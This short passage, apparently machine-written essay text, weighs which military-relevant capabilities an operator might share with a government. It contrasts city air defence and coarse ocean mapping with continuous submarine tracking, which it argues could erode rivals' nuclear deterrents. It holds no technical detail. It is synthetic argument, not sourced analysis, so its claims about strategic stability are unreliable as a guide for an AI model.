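An operator could answer questions about short-range defences for cities, or about mapping ocean life at a resolution too coarse to follow a submarine, but continuous tracking of submerged vessels is different. Giving a new enrichment method to one trusted government limits how far it spreads, but doing the same with submarine tracking might be the worst choice. That country would gain an advantage over every rival's deterrent, and a rumour would be enough for the rivals to start preparing for the worst.
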